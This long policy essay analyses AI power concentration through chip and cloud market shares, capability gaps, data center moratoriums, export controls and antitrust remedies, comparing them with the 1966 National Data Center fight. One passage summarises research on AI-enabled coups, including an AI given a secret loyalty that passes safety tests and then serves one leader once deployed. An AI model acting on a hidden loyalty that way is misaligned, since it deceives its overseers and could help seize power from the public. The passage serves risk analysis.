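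Fewer companies make the chips than own them. Nvidia's chips accounted for 83 percent of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the stages of production on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which American antitrust agencies use. The index adds up the squares of every company's percentage share. Four equal companies score 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal companies that would produce it:

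| Stage | Score | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu concludes that the public debate focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry. The high scores are convincing, because a chip designer has nowhere else to go for these steps. The two low scores depend on how one measures the market. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic make up most of the frontier AI market. If they have more than half of it, they alone add at least 1,250 to the score, which is more than Akimitsu's total. The cloud score has the same problem. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* cites a combined share of 74 percent for the three largest cloud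 companies in 2023, which implies a score of at least 1,825.

### Capability

More companies compete to build capable models than to make chips. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also found that the number of developers with a model nobody can beat at the same price rose from two to eight in three years. A model usually keeps that position for only a few months. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that in March 2026, six developers, two of them Chinese, were within 25 points of one another on the Arena leaderboard, where people choose the better of two answers. By the standard formula for such ratings, a 25-point lead means people prefer the higher-rated model about 54 percent of the time.

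Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* calls the leading models "nearly indistinguishable from one another," but warns that many tests are becoming too easy to reveal differences between them. Models with similar scores may therefore still differ a great deal.

*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, follow some months behind the best closed ones. Estimates of the gap depend on the test:

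- **General capability:** four months on average in early 2026, by Epoch AI's index.
- **Cybersecurity:** six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put it at four to seven, down from six to ten, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports.
- **Public and private tests:** four to six months on tests whose questions anyone can see, but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, according to *How far behind are open models?* Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions.

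All these figures understate the leaders' advantage, because outsiders can compare only the models they can use, and the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. A company can use such a model for its own research for months before anyone else can buy access to it, and the government may not know what the model can do.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, but argues that a lead of a few months will mean a much larger difference in ability if AI greatly speeds up AI research. For example, if automated research made a year's worth of today's progress every month, a company three months ahead would be ahead by three years of progress at today's pace.

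### Data

Nobody has a good measure of how concentrated data are, and the OECD gives no market shares for them, but it describes how a company could get ahead. Users ask a model questions and correct its mistakes, the company trains the next model on those interactions, and the better model attracts more users. OpenAI's products have around a billion users, and Google and Meta can also draw on data from their search engines and social networks. Companies can sign exclusive contracts for other data. A newcomer can still collect public web pages, but it can't collect users' conversations with a rival's model.

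The Center would have had data that no company could collect for itself, because the law makes people report their incomes to the tax office. AI companies still lack those records. To train a model on them, a company would need the government's cooperation, which privacy laws and the states' control of their own files would limit, though imperfectly.

### Whether concentration is the problem

People who study AI disagree about whether having few developers is a danger at all.

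Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that outperform human experts could replace those people and obey a single leader. The head of a company could also give its AI a secret loyalty. The AI might pass every safety test and then act on that loyalty once an army had adopted it. Or a few officials could keep the best AI to themselves and use it for planning and cyberattacks. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI for hidden loyalties, giving several groups access to the best systems, and having governments buy critical AI from more than one supplier.

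*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), estimates a 23 percent or so chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers want, and nonplus says the number rests largely on gut feeling. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Company leaders acting alone account for about 8 percentage points, mainly because their own government could see what they were doing and stop them.

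Others would rather have few developers, or one. They worry more about an accident or a terrorist than about a powerful company. They argue that rivals who are afraid of losing will skip safety work, and that each additional developer is another place a dangerous model could be stolen from. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that a race in the late stages of development could leave no time for precautions. If a safety-minded project with good values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help it. Cotra, who wants to prevent one company from dominating, concedes that keeping several companies level leaves each with less time to make its systems safe. AISI adds that releasing the weights of a dangerous model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse," because nobody can recall the copies.

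*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) accepts those dangers but rejects the remedy. Konwinski, a founder of the software company Databricks, objects that it would let a handful of private companies decide who may work on the best systems and what research those people may do.

The price of a given quality of language model fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD. This gives some support to people who think competition is already enough to limit concentration in AI. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance, and that vigorous competition among five major American companies was preventing centralized control. But the OECD expects the risks to competition to grow, because the same few companies own the cloud computers,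 build models and sell the products that use them.

Much of this disagreement is about whether a short lead can become permanent. If leads are temporary, customers can switch, and ordinary competition policy is probably enough. But if a lead can become permanent, today's close race could end within months of one company automating its research. Nobody has yet seen that happen, so the current rankings can't show whether a lead would last.

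### Refusing and forbidding

The United States has many veto points, where a policy change can be blocked. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis showed that the more people have to agree to a change, the harder it is to leave the status quo. This helped opponents of the Center, because the data would stay on scattered tapes unless the government decided to build the Center. The same veto points make AI harder to limit, because companies will keep training larger models by default.

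Suppose a bill must pass a committee and a floor vote in each house of Congress and then get the president's signature. If it has a 70 percent chance at each of these five stages, and the stages are independent, it becomes law 17 percent of the time (0.7^5). The other 83 percent of the time it fails, which is a win for opponents of a public data center if the bill would fund the center, but a win for an AI company if the bill would restrain the company. A popular bill tends to do well at every stage, so the true odds are less lopsided, but they still favor whoever prefers the status quo.

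An existing law can let an official act without new legislation. For frontier models, the federal government has so far relied mostly on promises. The White House reviews some closed models for cyber risk, but companies take part voluntarily, and the reviews reportedly do not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. On September 29, 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment with President Trump. Görgen (2026), in the critical commentary *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and lets no public authority punish anyone.

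### Who gains and who pays

The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered another reason why some proposals fail. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he argued that people organize when a policy would help or hurt them a lot, and seldom bother when it would affect them only slightly. A subsidy for one industry often passes, because the industry lobbies for it and each taxpayer loses only a few cents. Wilson called this *client politics*. He used the term *entrepreneurial politics* for the reverse case, in which a few companies would pay for a law that helps everyone a little. Such a law usually needs a politician or campaigner who can use a scandal to get the public's attention.

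The Center had no strong client. The few economists who would have gained most from it had less power than the agencies that stood to lose control of their data. Gallagher was the kind of entrepreneur Wilson described, but the Center was an easy target because no industry would lose money if it failed.

A law to limit AI concentration would face richer opponents. Its costs would fall on a few companies that can afford lobbyists, while its benefits would be spread over people who may never know what it prevented. Such laws sometimes pass. In September 1966, less than two months after Gallagher's hearings, Congress put car design under federal safety standards despite the industry's resistance. Ralph Nader had published a book about dangerous cars, and General Motors had then been forced to apologize in the Senate for hiring detectives to follow him. A similar campaign against AI concentration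 would be harder, because car crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year, while nobody can yet point to victims of an AI-enabled coup.

Timing makes this worse. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. The Center's critics could picture the harm in advance because people knew what a file was, and many had read George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They may have pictured it wrongly, but the Center was easy to stop because it was still only a plan. Frontier AI is already in use, and its effects are still uncertain. Collingridge advised favoring choices that people can reverse later. By that standard, releasing a dangerous model's weights and letting a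 whole government depend on one supplier are both bad choices.

### The two cases compared

| | The Center, 1966 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A small office in the Budget Bureau | Several of the world's richest companies |
| Money | $260,000 for a first archive; services rising to about $10 million a year | About $50 billion for OpenAI's compute in 2026 alone |
| Approval needed | Congress, for the full-scale version | No general federal license to train a model; many narrower permissions |
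| Default outcome | No Center | Companies keep building |
| Organized beneficiaries | A few economists | Developers, chipmakers, cloud companies and investors |
| Stage of development | A proposal | In daily use around the world |
| Substitutes | Small matching projects, separate agency files, surveys | Rival models and open ones months behind; almost none for the best chips |
| How easily people picture the harm | Easily: a government file on everyone | Easily for cyberattacks; with difficulty for a secretly loyal AI |

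Nearly every difference in the table makes private AI harder to stop than the Center was. OpenAI's planned spending is roughly 500 times what Dunn's full service would have cost in a year, so the difference in money matters even after allowing for inflation. The effect of substitutes is more mixed. Rivals could replace a banned model, but their presence also means a country could restrain one company without losing the benefits of AI.

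### Which of the old tactics still work

Delay limits a project only if someone can block it in the meantime. The National Data Center could not go ahead while the Budget Bureau studied it further, but an AI company can keep training models while a committee studies it. Even an enforced pause might not reduce concentration. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that critics of a slowdown fear it would strengthen the largest developers just as others are trying to catch up. That depends on whom the pause covers, since a pause for everyone would preserve the leaders' position, while one for the leaders alone would let their rivals close the gap. Waiting for the boom to end might not help either. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that dominant firms could buy up failing rivals after a crash, as happened with the railroads,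 unless regulators act first.

Bargaining over the design also requires someone who can block the project. Charles Schultze gave up the file on everyone because he hoped to save the rest of the plan. An AI company has less reason to make a similar concession to a committee that cannot block its project, although it may do so to avoid a law or a scandal.

Investigation and publicity don't require a veto point. Congress can summon a company's officers as easily as a budget official, and a modern equivalent of Senator Long's survey of federal files would be a survey of who has how many chips and which unreleased models. A broad coalition can also form against a company. In the 1960s these tactics could stop the Center by themselves, but against a private company they can only help bring about a law, a court case or a refusal by someone whose consent the company needs.

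AI companies need a good deal of consent, which is the best argument against calling their position the opposite of the Center's. Their data centers need land and electricity, their chips may need export licenses, and governments can review their mergers and set terms for selling in their markets. They also want government contracts. The executive branch can refuse many of these things under existing laws, which is partly why nonplus rates a takeover by a company alone as less likely than one involving a head of government.

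The reply is right about how many permissions there are, but most of them cover narrower questions than whether a model should exist. A county board that rejects a building affects only where the chips will go, since the company can try the next county. The hardest refusals to avoid would be at the top of the supply chain, where only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Only a few governments can use that veto, and they may not want to use it to spread power. One of the two most likely routes on nonplus's list is a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company, in which case the official who could stop the company would be its partner.

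## Limits on AI computing: land, electricity and chips

A company can train an AI model without a federal license, but it needs permission to build a data center for the chips. A large AI data center can use a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a big nuclear reactor produces, and cover hundreds of acres. Several public bodies can refuse something the project needs. The closest equivalent today to Gallagher's hearings is a county zoning meeting, where opponents can object to a plan that can't go ahead without approval.

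### The permissions a data center needs

| What the developer needs | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|
| Land where the rules allow a data center | City council or county board, sometimes the voters |
| A connection to the power grid | Electric utility or regional grid operator |
| Terms for buying electricity | State utility commission |
| Water, and permits for generators | Water utility; state environmental agency |
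| Tax breaks | State legislature, city or county, sometimes the voters |

Many counties used to allow data centers "by right," meaning a developer who met the written rules got a permit automatically. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* reports that Loudoun and Fairfax counties in Virginia, among others, now require a special permit, with noise studies and a public hearing. Elected officials can now refuse projects that a clerk would once have approved. Warrenton, Virginia, went further and removed data centers from its list of permitted uses. Where the law rules out a ban, AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide for campaigners, recommends adding conditions to the approval process and rejecting applications that don't meet them.

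The utility then studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. Utilities generally have a duty to serve customers in their area, so they seldom refuse outright, but a developer may have to wait years for the equipment. States can also restrict data centers. According to a survey by the law firm McGuireWoods, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), Texas halted new grid connections for data centers pending an audit involving ERCOT, its grid operator. Pennsylvania made local consent a condition of state permits.

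State utility commissions decide who pays for the power lines that data centers need. Suppose a utility has a million household customers and spends $500 million on new lines for one data center. If it spreads the cost evenly over their bills, each household pays $500. If the data center pays through a separate rate, the households pay nothing, unless its operator leaves before covering the cost. Commissions can guard against that by requiring a long contract with minimum payments. S&P Global (2026) expects the commissions to have growing influence over which projects go ahead.

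State officials can also block data centers by refusing water and air permits. Data centers keep diesel generators for power failures, and some run gas turbines while they wait for a grid connection. In October 2026, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits. The trade publication DCD called this a de facto moratorium in *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*.

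Refusing a project a tax break can make another site cheaper, but it doesn't forbid the project. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, now have to approve any special tax district worth more than $10 million, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*.

Zoning boards consider how a building will affect its neighbors, and utility commissions consider how it will affect customers' bills. None of these bodies normally considers how much computing power the owner already has.

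### A refusal in Indianapolis and another in Tucson

In 2025 Google asked Indianapolis to rezone 468 acres in Franklin Township, mostly farmland, for a data center that would cost more than $1 billion. The city's development commission approved the request, but the City-County Council had the final say. Residents objected to the noise, the loss of farmland, and the likely effect on their electric bills and water. Michael-Paul Hart, the Republican who represented the area on the majority-Democratic council, also opposed the plan. On September 22, as the council was about to vote, Google's lawyer announced that the company was withdrawing.

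*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) includes Google's data center project among several case studies of cancellations. Like Gallagher, the project's opponents won without a vote because the other side expected to lose one. But Google had plenty of other sites, including a $2 billion data center in Fort Wayne, in the same state, whereas the Budget Bureau had planned only one Center.

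Tucson's city council voted against a data center project in 2025, but the project survived. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted to build on 290 acres just outside the city. In June, county supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell and rezone the land. The site had to become part of Tucson to get city water, and in August the council voted 7 to 0 against annexing it. Beale then switched to a cooling system that needed much less water and kept the project in the county. In December, the state utility commission approved its electricity contract. The council could withhold city water, but it had no power over the land or the electricity.

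These are examples of displacement, and researchers have found others. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, pointed out that several large projects on an early list of blocked data centers had no local opposition. The companies had withdrawn a proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. Daniel Aldrich, a political scientist who studies disputes over unpopular facilities, says in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* that developers who meet organized resistance "don't stop building: They relocate."

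The location of the bans makes it easier for companies to build elsewhere. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, September 2026) found that bans were mostly in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new facilities were going to rural ones. Moving still takes time and may mean giving up a better power supply, so a local refusal can delay a company without reducing how much it eventually builds.

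### How much construction opponents have stopped

Estimates of the effect vary widely because their compilers count different things. The best known come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, whose analysts use language models to help find disputes. Data Center Watch counts delayed projects as well as blocked ones, and values them at what the developers planned to spend. It warned in its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* (2025), that blaming delays on opposition alone would oversimplify, since power supply and the market also play a part.

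Heatmap Pro, a commercial data service, counts only cancellations that followed local opposition. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports Heatmap Pro's figures. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, keeps a similar tracker. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae's count of projects stopped by community opposition more than doubled in a year. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis instead checked, project by project, whether local moratoriums would cause delays.

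| Compiler | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed | 75 in the first quarter of 2026 ($130 billion); 45 in the second ($68 billion) |
| Heatmap Pro | Projects canceled | 6 in 2024; 25 in 2025 (4.7 gigawatts) |
| Relae | Projects stopped | 7 in the third quarter of 2025; 16 in the third quarter of 2026 ($64 billion) |
| SemiAnalysis | Planned capacity in moratorium areas that is likely to be late | 2.3 of 21 gigawatts, as of October 2026 |

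The figures in the first row come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). TechSpot adds that the second-quarter projects made up more than half of the large developments the group began tracking in that period. A fall from 75 to 45 in one quarter is not enough to show that opposition is fading. According to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), local governments formally denied seven of Relae's 16 projects and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

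SemiAnalysis found that more than 300 local moratoriums were likely to delay only three projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most of them don't affect a planned project because of its site, permit or timeline. For instance, a city's ban may not cover land just outside its limits, or the developer may already have its permit. The moratorium in Edmond, Oklahoma, stops the city from accepting new applications until June 30, 2027, so it wouldn't delay a company that planned to apply after that date.

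This finding is compatible with Relae's, since denials or withdrawals, not bans, stopped most of the projects Relae counted. SemiAnalysis also left out a pause by the Texas environmental agency, which could matter a good deal because so much is being built in Texas. The 2.3 gigawatts that the moratoriums are likely to delay could run about 1.6 million chips as powerful as an Nvidia H100, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million in December 2025. But SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027 alone, about 17 times as much as the moratoriums are likely to delay.

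Shortages may be delaying more construction than protesters are. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), the data company Sightline Climate estimates that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late because of limited power, scarce grid equipment and opposition. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reject a similar claim about the United States. They trace it to a Bloomberg article that other outlets exaggerated, and urge people to read each project's filings instead. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports figures from the real estate firm CBRE showing that construction in the main American markets reached a record in the first half of 2026. Only 1.4 percent of the space in those markets was vacant, so customers were still taking nearly all the finished space.

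### Moratoriums, ballots and polls

Local governments had passed more than 530 laws banning or restricting data centers by August 2026, according to a Heatmap count in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* Heatmap's count is higher than SemiAnalysis's 300 partly because it includes restrictions that stop short of a pause. Some places rejected moratoriums, including Cheyenne, Wyoming, and Gardner, Kansas, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

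States have been more cautious. Maine's legislature voted to ban new data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project already under development, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. So New York became the first state with a moratorium on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order covering projects that need more than 50 megawatts. It will last up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, not all of them data centers, were then waiting to connect to the state's grid.

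*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that other governors and legislatures were hesitating to follow New York. New York's own lawmakers thought the order was too weak, and *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported on December 2 that a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul.

Voters have been much less hesitant than governors. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, found at least 50 local measures on data centers in 13 states in 2026. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters had decided 47 of them by November 4 and chose tighter controls in 46. In Monterey Park, California, 88 percent voted for a permanent ban. The places that hold such votes are probably those where people were already angry, so these results overstate opposition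 nationwide.

Polls also show opposition, though by smaller margins. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) puts opposition to a data center in one's own area at more than 70 percent. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a lower figure. These polls are better evidence of public opinion than Yorsz had for 1966.

### A coalition like that of 1966, with different complaints

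Opponents of data centers come from both parties, as the National Data Center's did. Bisnow, a real estate news site, describes moratorium bills by Republicans in Maryland and Oklahoma, each covering data centers of 100 megawatts or more. Data Center Watch counted 14 states with proposals for statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and the proposals came from both parties. Developers had moved beyond their usual markets into rural places with little experience of such projects. Fortune (2026) reports that a rumor sometimes started a campaign before any company had filed a plan. Experts told the magazine that there was little evidence for claims that China was behind the opposition.

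In 1966 people feared what the government might learn about them and how it might use the information. Today's opponents of data centers mostly object to the electricity, water and land the buildings will use and the noise they will make. Some also worry that AI will take jobs. Few complain that Google or OpenAI will become too powerful, and most of their complaints would apply equally to a data center owned by a small company or a university.

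This gives the opponents strong local support, because anybody can picture a higher electric bill. But it also lets a company answer many of their objections with money. It can pay for its own power plant, cool the chips with less water, build a wall against the noise and give the school district new revenue. Gallagher objected to joining the files at all, so no such payment would have satisfied him.

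Pennsylvania's rules require data center developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure. This protects households, but Amazon can raise the money far more easily than a start-up can. Conditions meant to protect local residents could therefore leave the largest companies owning a greater share of the data centers that still get built.

### The federal response

President Trump has tried to make data centers easier to build and more popular. In *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an executive order of July 23, 2025, he told agencies to speed up environmental reviews of large projects and to offer federal land. The next day the Energy Department named four of its sites for AI data centers. Building on federal land could bypass a local zoning board, though the site would still need electricity.

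The Ratepayer Protection Pledge responds to the complaint about bills by aiming to keep households from paying for data centers. *WATCH LIVE* (Rowe, 2026) reported in July that Trump was about to announce that 23 governors had signed it. That month he condemned New York's moratorium and accused Hochul of acting for political reasons (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). In August he urged communities to welcome data centers for the jobs and tax revenue (St. George, 2026, *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing*).

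Some supporters of data centers want the president to override the states. Overcash (2026) argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that existing law gives the administration the tools to do so. States would certainly sue, since they have traditionally regulated land use. The administration may also be reluctant because many of the people who voted against data centers in November also vote Republican. Local refusals thus depend partly on whether the federal government tolerates them. Gallagher didn't have this problem, since he was a member of Congress.

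### Chips and export licenses

The federal government has a stronger veto over chips, but it applies only when they leave the country or change hands abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips are powerful enough to control. Licensing one then works roughly like this:

1. The seller checks where the chip is going and who will own it. A sale to a company based in China may need a license even if the chip goes to another country.
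2. If the rules require a license, the seller applies to the bureau, which consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy.
3. The agencies apply a published policy. For some buyers they start from a presumption of refusal, and for others they weigh each case.
4. The bureau approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses. Until it approves, the seller may not ship.

The default for chip exports favors restriction, as it did with the Center, because an official can stop a sale by doing nothing, without a vote in Congress. But the executive branch can loosen the policy just as easily. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 percent of the revenue. The same day, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million.

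The rules also allowed a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips to rent them from a data center in another country, since the chips never entered China and the rental was not an export. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that advanced AI chips now need a license if they are used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The government still licenses the hardware, based on who will use it, rather than the rental itself.

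The rule is too new for there to be much evidence of its effects. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely. The sources have an interest in the outcome, and some access may continue through licenses or evasion. If the forecast is right, the rule would slow one of the companies whose open-weight models compete with those of the leading American developers.

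Chinese developers can also switch to Chinese chips. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to the technology news site TechNode. Weaker chips can answer users' questions more easily than they can train a new frontier model, so this shows only that Chinese chips can replace foreign ones for some work. Over time, the controls may give Huawei the customers it needs to improve.

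Whether or not they succeed, the export rules aim at national advantage, not at spreading compute more widely. Chinese companies own 5 percent of the world's AI compute. If the rules eliminated half of that and changed nothing else, the share of the five big American owners would rise from 71 percent to nearly 73 percent. To reduce concentration by controlling chips, a government would have to limit how many one company could buy at home, and export law doesn't give the Commerce Department that power.

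### Why slowing construction may not spread power

Even a refusal that worked everywhere would buy less time than it seems to. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that this algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. Suppose a company loses half of its compute, and its efficiency keeps improving at that rate. It is back at its old level when efficiency has doubled:

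6^t = 2, so t = ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 0.39 years, or about 4.6 months.

A company that lost nine-tenths of its compute would need ln 10 / ln 6 years, or about 15 months. In these times the company would regain its earlier effective compute, not catch up with its rivals. Rivals that keep all their chips and make the same discoveries will still have twice the effective compute of the company that lost half.

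The calculation also assumes that losing chips doesn't slow the discoveries. This is doubtful because researchers need chips to test new ideas. If the loss cut the yearly improvement from sixfold to threefold, recovery would take ln 2 / ln 3 years, or about 7.6 months.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do, but that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

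That number makes New York's 50-megawatt limit look rather high as a limit on frontier AI. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum, then about 32,000 of them could do 10^26 operations in 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would use about 45 megawatts. A site small enough to be exempt from the moratorium could therefore train a model that requires 10^26 operations. Companies want gigawatts mainly because they also have to run experiments and serve hundreds of millions of users. Blocking large sites would restrict that work more than it would restrict any single training run.

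Whether a cut reduces concentration depends on who bears it. Imagine four companies that own 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of all compute. The Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. The table shows what three different cuts would do to it:

| Who loses half of their compute | New shares (percent) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
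| Only the smallest company | 42.1, 31.6, 21.1, 5.3 | 3,241 |
| Only the largest company | 25, 37.5, 25, 12.5 | 2,813 |

The first cut removes half of the world's compute but leaves concentration unchanged, while the second removes only a twentieth and makes the market more concentrated. Someone who fears that AI is moving too fast might welcome the first cut, but it wouldn't help someone who fears that a few companies are becoming too powerful.

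In practice, local opposition probably falls between the first two rows. A moratorium applies to every applicant, but companies that already have buildings and permits keep them, so a newcomer loses more. When space runs short, a company that owns data centers can serve its own AI developers first, while developers who rent have to pay more or wait. The best counterargument is that the largest companies also have the largest plans and attract the most protest, as Google did in Indianapolis. If refusals blocked a larger part of their growth than of other companies' growth, their share would fall.

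Nobody designs the refusals to have that effect, though. American zoning law regulates how people use land, and generally not who owns it, so a county board can't easily approve a data center for a small developer and reject the same building for Google. To treat companies differently by size, the government has to use laws about companies, such as those on mergers and monopolies.

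## Limits on AI companies: competition law, data rights and state laws

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids *monopolizing*. Courts take this to mean having monopoly power and getting or keeping it by shutting rivals out, rather than by selling a better product. A company that pulled far ahead in AI through better research would therefore break no competition law, even if it became a monopoly. The government can act against concentration only if it can block a merger or prove misconduct.

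### Mergers, partnerships and cloud services

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying all or part of a company if the effect may be "substantially to lessen competition." In December 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals used. British and European regulators were also investigating the $40 billion deal, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later, before any trial. Nvidia couldn't close the deal during the reviews, so delay was enough to stop it, as it was with the Center.

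The big cloud companies have mostly avoided such fights by investing in AI developers instead of buying them. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic did not qualify for a merger review. It decided the same about Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, because Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that such partnerships could tie a developer to one cloud and give the investor confidential information about a competitor, but the commission published the report without suing anyone. A company can also license a rival's technology and hire its leaders, as Nvidia did with the chip designer Groq in December 2025 for a reported $20 billion. The rival remains a legally separate company, which makes it harder to show that a merger took place.

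In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as *gatekeepers* under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a European law on very large platforms. Gatekeepers must, among other things, let customers take their data elsewhere. These rules would help an AI developer change cloud providers, but they would not reduce the number of chips Amazon and Microsoft own.

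### What the Google search remedy disperses

The competition ruling that matters most for AI so far came from a case about search engines. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying Apple and others to make it their exclusive default. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he refused on September 2, 2025, because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints (Mehta 2025, *United States v. Google LLC*). He banned the exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for default placement. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, including AI companies, so that its dominance in search would not carry over into AI.

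The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which Mehta issued that December, explains how the sharing should work:

1. A company applies to become a "qualified competitor." It has to meet security standards, agree to audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete with Google. It must qualify again every year.
2. A technical committee recommends whether to accept the company, and Google can object in court.
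3. Google hands over parts of its index of the web, along with records of what people searched for and clicked on.
4. The competitor may use the data to improve a search engine, search ads or an AI product that answers general questions. It may not sell the data or pass them on without permission.

In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to share search data under the Digital Markets Act, which does not require proof that Google broke competition law.

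| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Parts of the web index; searches and clicks | Searches, clicks and the ranking of results |
| Who can get them | Approved competitors, including AI companies | Search engines, and chatbots that search the web, with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU |
| Use in AI | Any product that answers general questions | Improving search only; no training of general-purpose models |
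| Length | Six years | Up to five years for each recipient |
| Status | On appeal | Due to start in January 2027; Google has asked a court to suspend it |

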